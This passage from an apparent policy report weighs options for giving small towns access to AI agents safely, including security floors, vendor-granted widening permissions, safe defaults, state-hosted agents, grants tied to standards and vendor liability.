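| Grants tied to standards | Federal or state taxpayers, often with a local share | The grant office | It loses the money, but may still buy an agent |
| Liability for suppliers or vendors | The company or its insurer after a breach, and customers through prices | A court, after the harm | It may recover less if its own neglect contributed |

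If all access depended on meeting the security floor, the town's two IT staff would have to find about 450 hours for setup before the building department got any help from an agent. The rule is easy to understand, and it would keep agents out of badly run networks. But it would set the same requirement for an agent that drafts letters as for one that issues permits, and it would give the weakest towns the strongest reason to look for a substitute.

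Under a system of widening permissions, the vendor would unlock the three levels described earlier one at a time, as the town showed it had the controls for each. To reach Level 3, for example, the town would have to restore a file from backup and show the vendor the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI recommend similar stages, but they leave the decision to the organisation running the agent rather than to the vendor.

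A vendor might grant extra permissions too easily, since customers may pay more for a more capable agent. It would also have to narrow those permissions again if the town stopped testing its backups or the agent began to behave oddly. But a vendor can be stricter about one extra permission than about the whole product, for the same reason that OpenAI and Anthropic can withhold their special cybersecurity functions.

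Safe defaults, such as read-only access, would help the town on the first day and require almost nothing from its staff. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already steer customers towards directories of vetted tools, though customers can add their own. The town could also switch off a default, so the vendor should require it to record who did so and why.

Having a state or regional body host the agent would go further, because specialists would run it and watch its logs. States have more experience with shared security services than with shared agents. New York, for example, monitors more than 100,000 local government computers. Ahern testified that ransomware incidents reported to the state fell from 14 in 2023 to zero in the first four months of 2026. At the 2023 rate, the state would have expected about 4.7 incidents in four months, with about a 1% chance of none. Luck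 is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but attackers' habits or other security improvements could account for some of it. Comparing counties with and without the service would be more convincing, but Ahern gave only one pair of cases, in which a county with the service cleared an intrusion in 37 minutes and a county without it took two days.

Florida's experience suggests that many towns would accept some oversight in return for help. The state buys security tools for local governments instead of sending them cash. Warren Sponholtz, Florida's chief information officer, testified at the same hearing as Darby that about 90% of the 226 applicants in the current round were willing to share security data with the state's operations centre. With that data, the state could check a town's defences continuously, which would be much better than a yearly form. But applicants for free tools are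 probably friendlier to the state than other towns.

Elsewhere, a host may not exist. Only about a fifth of state security chiefs told NASCIO and Deloitte that their states were moving towards statewide services for local bodies. Some local officials prefer independence, and a shared host would give attackers a single target, as the Texas IT provider did.

Grants can come with a condition that even a town with very weak security can meet. In Tennessee, more than 680 organisations became eligible for grants through the state's assessment programme, which required them to identify their security problems but not to fix them first. An official from a small town with no dedicated IT staff said that completing the review was achievable and had made the town eligible. A grant for agents could work the same way, with towns spending the money on MFA and backups first and being allowed to spend it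 on an agent later. But grant budgets change, and a town can't hire someone with money that may halve next year. Florida's programme received $30 million, $40 million and then $15 million in its last three funding rounds.

Liability would give vendors a reason to improve products before a breach. Under Tyler Technologies' terms, the town is responsible for what its agent does. If a court could hold the vendor responsible for unsafe defaults, the vendor would have to weigh the cost of fixing them against the cost of future claims. But a case could take years, and the town would need lawyers and evidence about what the agent did. A vendor that feared large claims might also refuse to sell to towns with weak security. That would amount to an access condition, and the town would have less chance to learn the rules or appeal.

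For the example town, the most practical arrangement is probably to combine safe defaults with permissions that widen, with a state service or grant paying for the basics. The town would have a limited agent from the start and would face a strict test only when it wanted the agent to change records. If it failed, the clerk would still have to update each file by hand, which would take little time.
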